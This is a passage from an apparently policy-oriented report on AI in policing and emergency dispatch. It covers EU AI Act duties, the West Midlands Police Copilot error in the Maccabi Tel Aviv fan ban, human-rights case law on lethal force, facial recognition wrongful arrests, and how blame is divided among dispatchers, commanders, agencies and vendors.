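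Six months is a short retention period for public safety logs. The Kenwood students, for example, sued almost thirteen months after the police handcuffed them. Both retention rules require a period suited to the system's purpose, so an agency could justify keeping logs of fatal calls for years, although other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. The rules also cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so if the vendor hosts the log, the agency needs a contract that lets it obtain a copy even after the vendor has become a possible defendant.

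Under the Act, a serious incident is an AI system failure that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. An agency that identifies one must immediately tell the vendor and the authority, though police forces need not hand over sensitive operational data. The vendor must report as soon as it establishes a reasonably likely link between the system and the harm, and no later than the deadlines in the table. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first.

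If the husband dies, the ten days start when the vendor or the agency becomes aware of the serious incident. An agency that never compares its downgraded calls with hospital records may never become aware of one. Once a vendor starts investigating, Article 73 requires it to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply to emergency-call tools from 2 December 2027. Article 73, which is in a different chapter, began to apply in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the rules that classify emergency-call tools as high-risk, so vendors of these tools probably don't have to report anything under Article 73 until December 2027.

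### A football match that never took place

These duties would have helped little in the best-documented British case, which began with ordinary office software. On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, played Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel with no away fans present. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, had recommended excluding them, mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police.

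The force's written report to the group said Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that an interviewee from the force traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Cooke was then the chief inspector of constabulary, the official who inspects police forces in England and Wales.

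The invented match did not cause the original ban, although some accounts suggest that it did. The order of events was:

- 1 October: A West Midlands officer spoke by video to Dutch police about violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.
- 9 October: The advisory group's chair asked the force for a clearer rationale for excluding away fans.
- 10 October: A police commander replied with a letter about Amsterdam that contained several inaccurate claims.
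- 16 October: The group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets.
- 24 October: The group met again, after public criticism, and received the report with the invented match.

The report still mattered, because the chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" and the ban stayed in place. According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee, the committee of MPs that oversees policing, some of the questionable information in the earlier letter of 10 October also came from an AI search. Cooke found that the police briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but he noted that the commanders would have had them in mind.

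It's hard to say how much difference the AI made. The force had grounds for concern, including intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to "arm themselves" against the visitors. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and attributed only the West Ham match to AI. Several others exaggerated what Maccabi's fans had done. The report said they had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said the one person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter.

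Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to give too much weight to evidence that fitted its view of the fans. He found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part. His letter gave preliminary views, but the committee agreed about confirmation bias. The invented match fitted what the force already thought, and some of the report's material had skipped the intelligence unit that should have checked it. Nobody seems to have believed the match simply because a machine produced it, which would have been automation bias.

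Poor records made the other errors harder to trace. The report put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000, but the figure in the force's records of its contact with the Dutch was about 2,000. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Nobody can establish what the Dutch said at the meeting on 1 October, because it wasn't recorded and the West Midlands officer threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

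### The denials and the correction

Craig Guildford, the chief constable, gave MPs two wrong explanations before the right one. On 1 December he told the Home Affairs Committee that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said "We do not use AI" and that an officer had "basically Googled" it, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban Maccabi*. Six days later he wrote that the source was Copilot. He offered a "profound apology" and said his earlier belief had been "honestly held", according to Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*.

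The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. But others in the force knew by then, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee called this "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". It also criticised the advisory group for failing to challenge the police, and the elected police and crime commissioner for seeming more concerned with defending Guildford than with holding him to account.

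If the employee had used Copilot through a work account, an administrator could probably have settled the matter in December by searching the account's history for "West Ham". However, the committee saw evidence that the use was unauthorised, and an agency may have no history to search when staff use tools it doesn't know about. A simpler safeguard is to require a source for each factual claim in a risk assessment. Anyone looking for a source for the West Ham match would have found that the match did not exist.

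Cooke's letter appeared on 14 January, and the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for the police, said she had lost confidence in Guildford. He retired two days later and was expected to receive his full pension, according to The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement*. The commissioner could have dismissed him but did not. Wood (2026), in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*, reported in July that he had left with almost £60,000.

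Retirement did not end the matter. On 19 January the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the watchdog for England and Wales, opened an investigation on its own initiative. The IOPC (2026) said that it would examine who prepared the report, what checks existed, how officers kept records and how the force used AI. By 26 August, according to an update from the IOPC (2026), it was investigating the conduct of five people:

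| Person | Possible finding | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Guildford | Gross misconduct | Failed to ensure enough scrutiny of the report |
| Senior officer who led its compilation | Gross misconduct | Failed to ensure that it was accurate, and may have presented information in a way that lacked impartiality |
| Staff member who did research | Gross misconduct | Took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings |
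| Senior officer who oversaw the operation | Misconduct | Lacked diligence, and impartiality towards Maccabi fans |
| Another senior officer | Misconduct | Failings in overseeing the report, and unbalanced references to the fans |

These are allegations, and the IOPC stressed that notifying someone of an investigation does not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow. Its August update announced no findings. In October the IOPC said it was running two investigations into AI-related gross misconduct, presumably including this one. Guildford can no longer lose his job, but a finding could still have consequences, such as a ban from policing. Another former chief constable, who had retired while under investigation in an unrelated case, was barred that same month.

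### Finding fault and finding causes

A conduct investigation is meant to establish whether a particular person broke a rule. This suits cases where someone hid an error or invented evidence, but it works less well when the rules were unclear. The IOPC itself warned in *Officers at risk of 'accidental' AI misconduct* (October 2026) that officers could commit misconduct without knowing it if their force's AI policy was out of date or badly explained.

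Derbyshire Constabulary authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting and summarising, on condition that nobody entered operational, sensitive or personal data. The IOPC (2026) is investigating an allegation that a detective entered such data and also used AI to assess risk and justify decisions. The policy helps investigators because they can compare the detective's conduct with a written rule. They may learn less from that comparison about why the alleged practice could have continued for up to thirteen months before the force referred it.

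Aviation separates the two questions. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the sole aim of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and it does not assign blame or liability. It works roughly as follows:

1. An independent body takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders.
2. Investigators interview the crew, and the law restricts the use of those statements for other purposes.
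3. The body publishes its findings and recommends changes to airlines, manufacturers or regulators.
4. A state that receives a recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

Police and courts can also run their own inquiries. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for smaller aviation errors. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an accidental violation to NASA within ten days, but not for crimes or deliberate acts.

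A safety investigation of the West Midlands case would examine why a report with an invented match could reach the advisory group unchecked, and whether the same could happen in the other 42 territorial forces in England and Wales. Cooke's inspection was closer to this model. He described his role as examining the force's effectiveness, not individual conduct, and planned to visit six other forces. One of his interviewees said plainly that Copilot had produced the match, after the chief constable had denied that the force used AI to prepare the report.

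That may have been luck, since inspectors also had some 200 documents to ask about. The interviewee also lacked the protection a pilot would have. The Home Secretary withdrew her confidence in Guildford on the day Cooke's letter appeared, and the IOPC asked the inspectorate for more evidence the following week. Other employees who find an invented fact in a report may now decide it's safer to stay quiet.

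In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the body that investigates American air crashes. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", much like a flight recorder. The case for both is stronger when many agencies use the same product, because a fault that kills a caller in one city may also be present in many others. The people running a local disciplinary hearing have no reason to look for it outside their own city.

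The comparison with aviation has limits. A plane crash is obvious, but a death after a wrongly downgraded call looks ordinary until someone checks the records. Aircraft carry standard recorders, whereas dispatch tools log whatever the vendor and agency chose. A board would also receive far more reports than it could investigate, so it would have to choose those that suggested a fault in a widely used system. And it would need legal power to obtain models and data from vendors, who might otherwise refuse, citing commercial secrecy.

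Families have a serious objection to protecting testimony, because it could keep the truth from them. The best answer is to protect what people tell safety investigators but not the log itself. After an emergency call, a family could then see when the AI's prompt appeared and when the call's priority changed, and use that record in court, even if the dispatcher's interview stayed confidential. A no-blame inquiry also can't replace the investigation that human-rights law requires after some deaths, or decide who should pay compensation.

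A new board may be unnecessary. In 2023 England set up the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates without assigning blame, protects what witnesses say and covers National Health Service ambulances. It would be well suited to examining a death caused by an ambulance service's software lowering a call's priority. The police have no close equivalent. A modest start would be to give police staff protection like that of American pilots. Those who promptly reported an accidental AI error would not be punished for it, but the protection would not cover anyone who concealed one.

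## Use of force, arrest and the right to life

When police in Europe kill someone because of an AI alert, human-rights law requires the state to justify the force, show that it planned for the possibility of error, and hold an investigation that can identify who was at fault. A confidential safety inquiry is not enough. If the alert leads to an arrest, the state needs evidence against the person it detains.

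Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life in 46 countries, including the UK. Its leading cases predate AI alerts, so applying them to these alerts requires some inference.

### When officers may rely on an alert

On 6 March 1988, British soldiers shot dead three members of the Provisional IRA in Gibraltar. The authorities believed that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by remote control, but they were unarmed and the car held no explosives. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that potentially lethal force must be no more than "absolutely necessary". It judged the soldiers and the planning of the operation separately:

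1. The soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to prevent an explosion. They were wrong, but their actions did not in themselves violate Article 2.
2. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar, had not allowed for errors in their intelligence, and had passed guesses to the soldiers as facts. The soldiers' training was to keep firing until a suspect was dead. These failures in planning and control violated Article 2.

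An officer who hears "man with a gun" over the radio can therefore honestly rely on it, but the agency may still be at fault for sending it. If the source is an unconfirmed camera alert, the agency should say so and plan an approach that lets officers check before they aim their weapons. At Kenwood, a cancelled alert reached officers as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, much as guesses were treated as facts in Gibraltar.

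In *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, only ten of the nineteen judges found a violation. The nine dissenters, Ryssdal, Bernhardt and colleagues (1995), warned against judging the operation with hindsight. Their concern is fair, but an agency that knows its software's false-alarm rate can foresee without hindsight that some alerts will be wrong.

In July 2005, London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man, after surveillance officers thought he might be a suicide bomber. A jury convicted the force of a health and safety offence, but prosecutors charged no individual officer. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision not to prosecute individuals in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016).

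### When police must act on an alert

Police can also violate Article 2 by doing nothing. Osman v. the United Kingdom (1998) concerned a London teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and eventually shot him and killed his father. The family said that the police had ignored months of warnings. In the judgment, *Osman v. The United Kingdom (Application no. 87/1997/871/1083)*, the European Court of Human Rights set a test with three parts:

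- The police knew, or ought to have known at the time, of a risk to the life of an identified person or people from someone's criminal acts.
- The risk was real and immediate.
- The police failed to take steps within their powers that they could reasonably have been expected to take to avoid it.

The family lost on Article 2 because the Court did not think the police had known enough at any decisive stage. The Court also said that police must respect the rights to liberty and private life when they try to prevent crime, so a duty to act does not necessarily require them to arrest anyone.

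Suppose software flags a woman's fourth emergency call as a sign that her former partner may kill her, and nobody opens the alert for two days. If the software has a good record, the police would struggle to argue that they could not have known of the risk, since they installed the software to find such cases. A phone call or a visit might have been enough. The duty is weaker if nearly all such alerts are false, or if the software names a neighbourhood and not a person. But the duty can cover a group of potential victims. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the Court found that Russia had done too little with advance information about an attack on a school in the region of Beslan.

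Buying a warning system may add to what an agency "ought to have known". If a woman has told the call-taker that her former partner has a gun, the agency also can't treat the absence of an alert as proof that she is safe.

Briggs (2022), in *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens' Lives?*, argues that judges praise Article 2 as a fundamental right but narrow the state's duty to save lives in practice. A family whose claim relies on a missed alert might therefore lose even with a sympathetic case.

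The Osman test covers threats from crime, so it does not fit the case of the husband whose emergency call the software downgraded. In medical cases, the Court usually treats one negligent mistake as a matter for national law. *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017) allows for a violation of Article 2 when staff knowingly deny someone life-saving emergency treatment, or when authorities know or ought to know of a systemic failure and do not fix it. One careless click would probably not meet that standard, but an agency's continued use of a tool it knew often mistook gasping for snoring would be much more likely to.

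### What the state must be able to show

When state agents kill someone, the state must investigate on its own initiative. *McCann and Others v The United Kingdom*, a case summary, quotes the European Court of Human Rights' standard of a "thorough, impartial and careful examination". The Gibraltar inquest met that standard, but in *Case of Kelly and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the Court found that British investigations into the deaths of nine men whom soldiers had shot at Loughgall in Northern Ireland did not.

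The investigators must be independent of the people involved and start promptly. Their inquiry must be able to establish whether the force was justified and who was responsible, and must involve the family and allow some public scrutiny. It does not have to end in a conviction.

After a shooting that followed an AI alert, investigators would need to know what the software displayed, what the dispatcher passed on and whether anyone had cancelled the alert. A police force that cannot produce records of this could violate Article 2 even if the shooting itself was lawful. The state would also find it hard to defend an inquiry in which the vendor tested its own model and nobody else could examine it.

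### How Detroit arrested the wrong man

In October 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Police sent a still from the security video for a facial recognition search, which returned an old driver's licence photo of Robert Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The search report had stated that the match was only a lead and did not give probable cause, the standard of evidence US law requires for an arrest.

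The next check was a photo lineup, but the person who picked out Williams was a security contractor who had seen only the video, so she was making the same comparison as the software. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by the ACLU, the civil-liberties group that represented him, says the detective then left important facts out of his warrant application, misleading the magistrate. It also says Detroit had no facial recognition policy at the time and had not trained its officers in the technology's risks.

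Detroit settled in June 2024. It agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and to change its procedures without admitting liability. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024):

| Problem in the Williams case | Rule under the settlement |
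|---|---|
| Police used the software for a shop theft | Searches only for specified violent crimes and first-degree home invasion |
| The contractor had not seen the thief in person | Only an eyewitness may view a lineup |
| The match was the reason for the lineup | Police need independent, reliable evidence against the suspect before the lineup |
| The arrest rested on the match and the lineup | Police need further independent evidence before an arrest or warrant request |
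| The magistrate allegedly lacked important facts | The warrant request must include the lead report, with its warnings |
| No specific policy or training | A written policy, training, and dismissal as the penalty for violations |

The officer who runs a lineup must not know which photo shows the suspect, and must present the photos one at a time. Examiners must disclose flaws in the image they searched with and how many other photos of the suspect the database contains. A newer photo of the suspect that did not match is evidence in his favour. Two commanding officers must approve an arrest in writing.

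The settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed a facial recognition lead. If police had no independent evidence, they had to notify the prosecutor. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. The policy requires police to keep the audit trail of searches for only a year, which is a weak point because Williams sued fifteen months after his arrest.

### Why a lineup does not confirm a match

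The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls a lineup based only on a face match "rigged". To see why, suppose a search returns eleven similar faces, one of which is the thief's, and police pick one to investigate. They have a 1 in 11 chance of picking the thief.

Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police suspected a man for reasons unrelated to his face, the witness might pick him 5% of the time if he was innocent. The witness's pick would then multiply the odds of his guilt by 12, giving a probability of about 55%. If software chose him because he looks like the thief, the witness might pick him 40% of the time even if he was innocent. The pick would then multiply the odds by only 1.5, giving a probability of about 13%. If the thief's photo was not in the database, the probability that the man is guilty is zero.

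Porcha Woodruff's arrest in Detroit in February 2023 shows how little further reviews can add when they all rely on the same resemblance. *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025) describes her case. After a carjacking, an examiner chose her from 73 candidates, and a colleague and a manager agreed. The victim then picked out a police photo of her that was eight years old from a lineup. A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant.

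Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not. The detective realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff, but believed she could not disregard a valid warrant. She tried and failed to reach the prosecutor's office. Woodruff spent the day in custody and then went to hospital with contractions. The charges remained in place for another 19 days. Detroit already required three people to sign off on a match. The later rule requiring independent evidence before a lineup would have helped her more, because someone would have had to look for facts about Woodruff herself.

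Judge Judith Levy nevertheless ruled for the detective in August 2025. A warrant generally protects the officer who obtained it unless the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the magistrate about something important. Leaving out a tattoo that did not match may have been negligent, but it did not meet that standard. Levy found compelling the argument that the facial recognition search had tainted the lineup, but she did not rule on it because Woodruff's lawyer declined to make it. The lawyer told Michigan Public (2025) that he would appeal.

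In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, went further in the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. He said the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The detective denies wrongdoing. The two rulings are compatible, because Woodruff's case included a lineup and Osorio's allegedly had no corroboration. Whether a match plus a lineup is enough is still undecided, so Detroit's policy is stricter than what these courts have required.

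A written policy alone does not prevent such arrests. According to Osorio's complaint, his local force already treated matches only as leads. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Her lawsuit alleges that a Fargo detective relied on an uncorroborated match, as Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* relays a Fox News report that police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges. If that is true, West Fargo's refusal should have been a warning, but nothing obliged Fargo to tell the magistrate about it.

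The same article quotes Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, who knows of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States after false facial recognition matches. The real number could be higher, because suspects may never learn that police used the software. According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, a judge excluded evidence in an Ohio murder investigation after a detective hid a facial recognition search from the court that issued the search warrant. Prosecutors appealed in January 2025.

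### When an alert alone can justify a stop in the United States

American police need less evidence for a brief stop than for an arrest. They need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime. The Supreme Court has not decided whether an AI alert can supply it alone, but three older kinds of alert offer some guidance:

- *An anonymous tip.* In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller said that a young man at a bus stop had a gun. The Supreme Court held that this did not justify stopping and searching him, because the police had no way to judge whether the caller was reliable. It left open whether schools and airports might need less evidence.
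- *A drug dog.* In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Court held that a dog's alert can give probable cause if the dog has done well in proper training or certification. The defendant can challenge that record.
- *A gunshot sensor.* In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a stop that followed alerts from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones, but emergency calls and other facts supported them. The court doubted that a single alert would have been enough.

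An AI alert is probably most like a police dog's. If police know from independent tests that an alert is usually right, it could justify a short stop. An unreviewed flag from a gun detector like Maryland's should not justify a stop, since such flags very rarely justify a police call. If a trained reviewer sees a rifle in the picture, the officer can rely on that observation as well. Even a correct alert may not indicate a crime in states where adults may carry guns in public, although in a school it usually would.

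A face match might justify asking someone for identification, but officers have to take the answer into account. In 2023, software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger had several forms of identification in his own name, including a driver's licence with his photo. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that an officer phoned his supervisor, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. According to the complaint, the officer later testified that the arrest had needed corroboration and had none. The licence should have greatly reduced any suspicion the match created.

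### Biometric identification under the AI Act

The EU AI Act has special rules for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The rules differ depending on whether police identify people live or search recorded images. They do not cover a gun detector that recognises only objects.

| | Live identification in public places | Search of recordings for a suspect |
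|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Finding certain victims and missing people, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes | A targeted search connected to an offence |
| Authorisation | From a court or independent authority, before use | From a court or an authority subject to judicial review, before use or within 48 hours |
| Main exception | In an emergency, police may start first and apply within 24 hours | None needed to identify an initial suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence |
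| Adverse legal decision based solely on the output | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Applies from | February 2025, where national law allows this use | December 2027 |

The exception for initial suspects seems to cover the kind of search that led to Williams, in which police had a picture of an unknown thief and wanted a name. In a similar European case, nobody would have to authorise the search, and the main protection would be the ban on decisions based solely on the match. That ban is weaker than Detroit's rule because a force could argue that, after a lineup, its decision was no longer based solely on the match. This argument should fail if the lineup only repeated the software's comparison, but the Act does not settle the question.

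Article 14(5) adds that nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if two checks are considered disproportionate. The rule could therefore fail to cover the uses most likely to end in arrest. Even where the rule applies, one of the two people may be the system's operator. After Woodruff's case, it seems more important that the second person sees evidence other than the two faces.

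### Discretion and equality in Bridges

An arrest can be unlawful because of what one officer did, but a whole facial recognition programme can also be unlawful because of how a force set it up. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras had probably scanned his face in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. The system compared passers-by with a watchlist and deleted the data of people who did not match. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found three faults:

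1. The legal framework gave officers too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where they used the cameras. The interference with privacy was therefore not "in accordance with the law".
2. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate because it wrongly assumed that the programme complied with privacy rights.
3. The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. This breached its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups.

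The third finding matters well beyond facial recognition. The Court understood why the vendor had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but said this did not release the police from their duty. The force also pointed out that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The Court did not think that was enough, because people also misidentify faces and because the duty concerns what the force must investigate beforehand.

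The Court did not find that the software was biased, and it rejected the argument that scanning Bridges had been disproportionate. After the ruling, the force could keep using the software under clearer rules. A British police force buying gun detection software would face the same equality duty, so it should test error rates across groups itself or commission an independent test.

### Armed robots in San Francisco

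Robots raise the question of who decides to kill more directly. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remote-controlled robots for deadly force in emergencies. Dallas police had already done this in 2016, when they used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots*, police chief William Scott called using robots for deadly force "a last resort option" for mass violence.

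After a week of protests, the supervisors unanimously reversed the decision. *In reversal, San Francisco bans police from using robots with lethal force* (Crowe, 2022) described the ban as temporary because the board sent the question back to a committee. The ban is still in place. Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, robots "will not be used as a deadly force option". Only trained operators may use them, and the department must log each use. A California law, AB 481, requires the department to report to the board every year. In 2025 the department had 17 robots and used small throwable ones seven times to find suspects, with no injuries, according to its *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

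The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* argues that robots make deadly force more likely because officers can kill impersonally and from a distance. This is plausible, but distance can also give officers time to wait because they aren't under fire. Under the McCann standard, that safety makes killing harder to justify, because an officer behind a wall can't claim self-defence and the force would have to be absolutely necessary to protect someone else.

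The San Francisco debate was about remote control, in which an officer sees a person through the robot's camera, judges whether they are a threat and decides whether to fire. With machine selection, software decides which person is the threat. It may then fire by itself or ask an officer to approve. Requiring approval leaves the decision to fire with the officer, but the officer's judgement may not be independent of the software's. In the simulated drone strikes, volunteers deferred to random advice.

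San Francisco's rule bans the police from using these robots to kill, whether a person or software selects the target. A rule that only required a human pilot would still let an officer steer the robot towards a man whom the software had marked as the gunman, and the police force could describe this as remote control.

### What an emergency can suspend

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets governments suspend some rights, but only in a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". A factory fire or a violent football crowd would not normally qualify, and an overwhelmed control room is not enough by itself. Each measure must go no further than the situation strictly requires, and the government must notify the Council of Europe.

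| Protection | During a valid emergency under Article 15 |
|---|---|
| Right to life | No suspension, except for deaths from lawful acts of war |
| Ban on torture and inhuman treatment | No suspension |
| Right to liberty | The state may extend detention powers, but courts can review whether this was necessary |
| Privacy | The state may allow more surveillance, within the same limits |

In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), the Court accepted that Turkey faced an emergency but still found that it could not hold a suspect for fourteen days or more without judicial supervision. A government might therefore allow more facial recognition during an emergency, but it could not abandon the McCann standard or the duty to investigate a death. In the United States, an urgent danger can excuse police from getting a warrant before entering a home, but it doesn't make a weak alert probable cause.

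Article 46 of the AI Act lets police and civil protection authorities facing an imminent threat to life start using a high-risk system before it has passed the usual conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. They must seek authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. This emergency exception does not allow officers to shoot or arrest someone on weaker evidence.

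If the authority refuses, the agency must stop using the system and immediately discard its outputs. The Act has a similar rule for live facial recognition. These rules protect people from the continued use of unlawful data, but they could destroy evidence if someone has already died. The duty to investigate is a reason to preserve that evidence, so national law should let independent investigators keep a sealed copy of the outputs that the police cannot use for anything else.

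## Who bears responsibility: operator, commander, agency or vendor

The European Court of Human Rights hears cases against states, so its rulings seldom settle which dispatcher, manager or company should be held responsible for a death. National courts, employers and the public have to decide who deserves blame and who must pay, and these may be different parties.

Take the man on the kitchen floor again, whose wife mistook his gasping for snoring and whose dispatcher accepted the tool's downgrade after three seconds. Suppose that he died, that the faster ambulance would probably have saved him, and that investigators established these facts:

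| Who | What they decided | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Accepted the recommendation | Gasping can sound like snoring, but not that the tool confuses them |
| Shift commander, who ran the control room that night | Worked with four dispatchers instead of six, told them to answer every prompt within ten seconds, and let the tool make recommendations at 90% confidence instead of the usual 95% | Staff were rushing, but not how often the tool was wrong |
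| Agency director | Bought the tool to shorten the queue and gave staff one day's training | The manual listed limitations, but nobody at the agency had read them |
| Vendor's engineers | Released the model and described its flaw on page 41 of the manual | In tests, it mistook gasping for snoring in one case in twenty |

The assumption that he would probably have lived is generous, because most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die even when help comes quickly. If the delay had cut his chance of survival from 30% to 15%, many courts would reject the family's claim whoever the defendant was, since he would probably have died even without the delay. Some US states, however, let families claim for the lost chance of survival.

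### The dispatcher

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) says that people can be held responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and are free to choose between suitable alternatives.

The dispatcher partly met both. The override button worked, and asking the wife one more question, such as whether his breaths were regular, might have revealed the problem. But other calls were waiting, and the commander had ordered quick answers. The dispatcher also didn't know what was on page 41, and the 91% score made it seem that the software had already taken the snoring into account.

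Ignorance excuses a person only if it isn't their own fault. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink. A dispatcher who had skipped the training would be in a similar position, but this dispatcher attended, and the trainers never mentioned gasping.

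Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think users should check in advance whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers must make this possible. A dispatcher can notice a confusing screen but can't test a model for rare errors. It seems fair to blame the dispatcher for not asking another question, but unfair to hold the dispatcher mainly responsible for the death.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the public may blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system over which that person had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

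One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no instrument that showed the water level directly. Misled by another reading, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

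Certification rules can have the same effect. Elish explains that in the United States, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. The vendor of a dispatch tool could similarly argue that the tool worked correctly because its screen displayed both "accept" and "reject".

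Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the woman, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off. News coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was inattentive, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely required intervention, which people do badly.

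Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give cancer patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the public heard about it nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. A death after a downgraded call may also come to light slowly, which would help the dispatcher. But the dispatcher could still be blamed for clicking on the prompt, because the log records who clicked.

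Elish studies perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and her idea doesn't mean that every operator is blameless. In 2018 a Houston jury convicted a 911 operator who had full control and knew what she was doing when she repeatedly hung up on callers.

The husband's family would gain little by suing the dispatcher personally. Many US states protect emergency call-takers unless they were grossly negligent or worse, and employers often cover the cost of claims. In Germany, the state takes over the liability of officials performing public functions and can recover the money from them only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The dispatcher is more likely to face discipline, as some West Midlands police staff may.

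### The commander

The commander never heard the call but largely decided how much attention it would get. At 120 calls an hour, six dispatchers would have had three minutes for each call, but four had only two. If it takes 110 seconds to talk to a caller and enter the details, the shortage cut the time left for everything else, including the tool's prompts, from 70 seconds to 10.

The commander may have been unable to find two more dispatchers that night. The other two decisions are harder to defend. At the usual 95% threshold, a recommendation scored at 91% would not have appeared. Because a call kept its original priority until someone accepted a change, the commander could have told busy staff to ignore the prompts. That might have lengthened the queue, but it would have been no worse than working without the tool.

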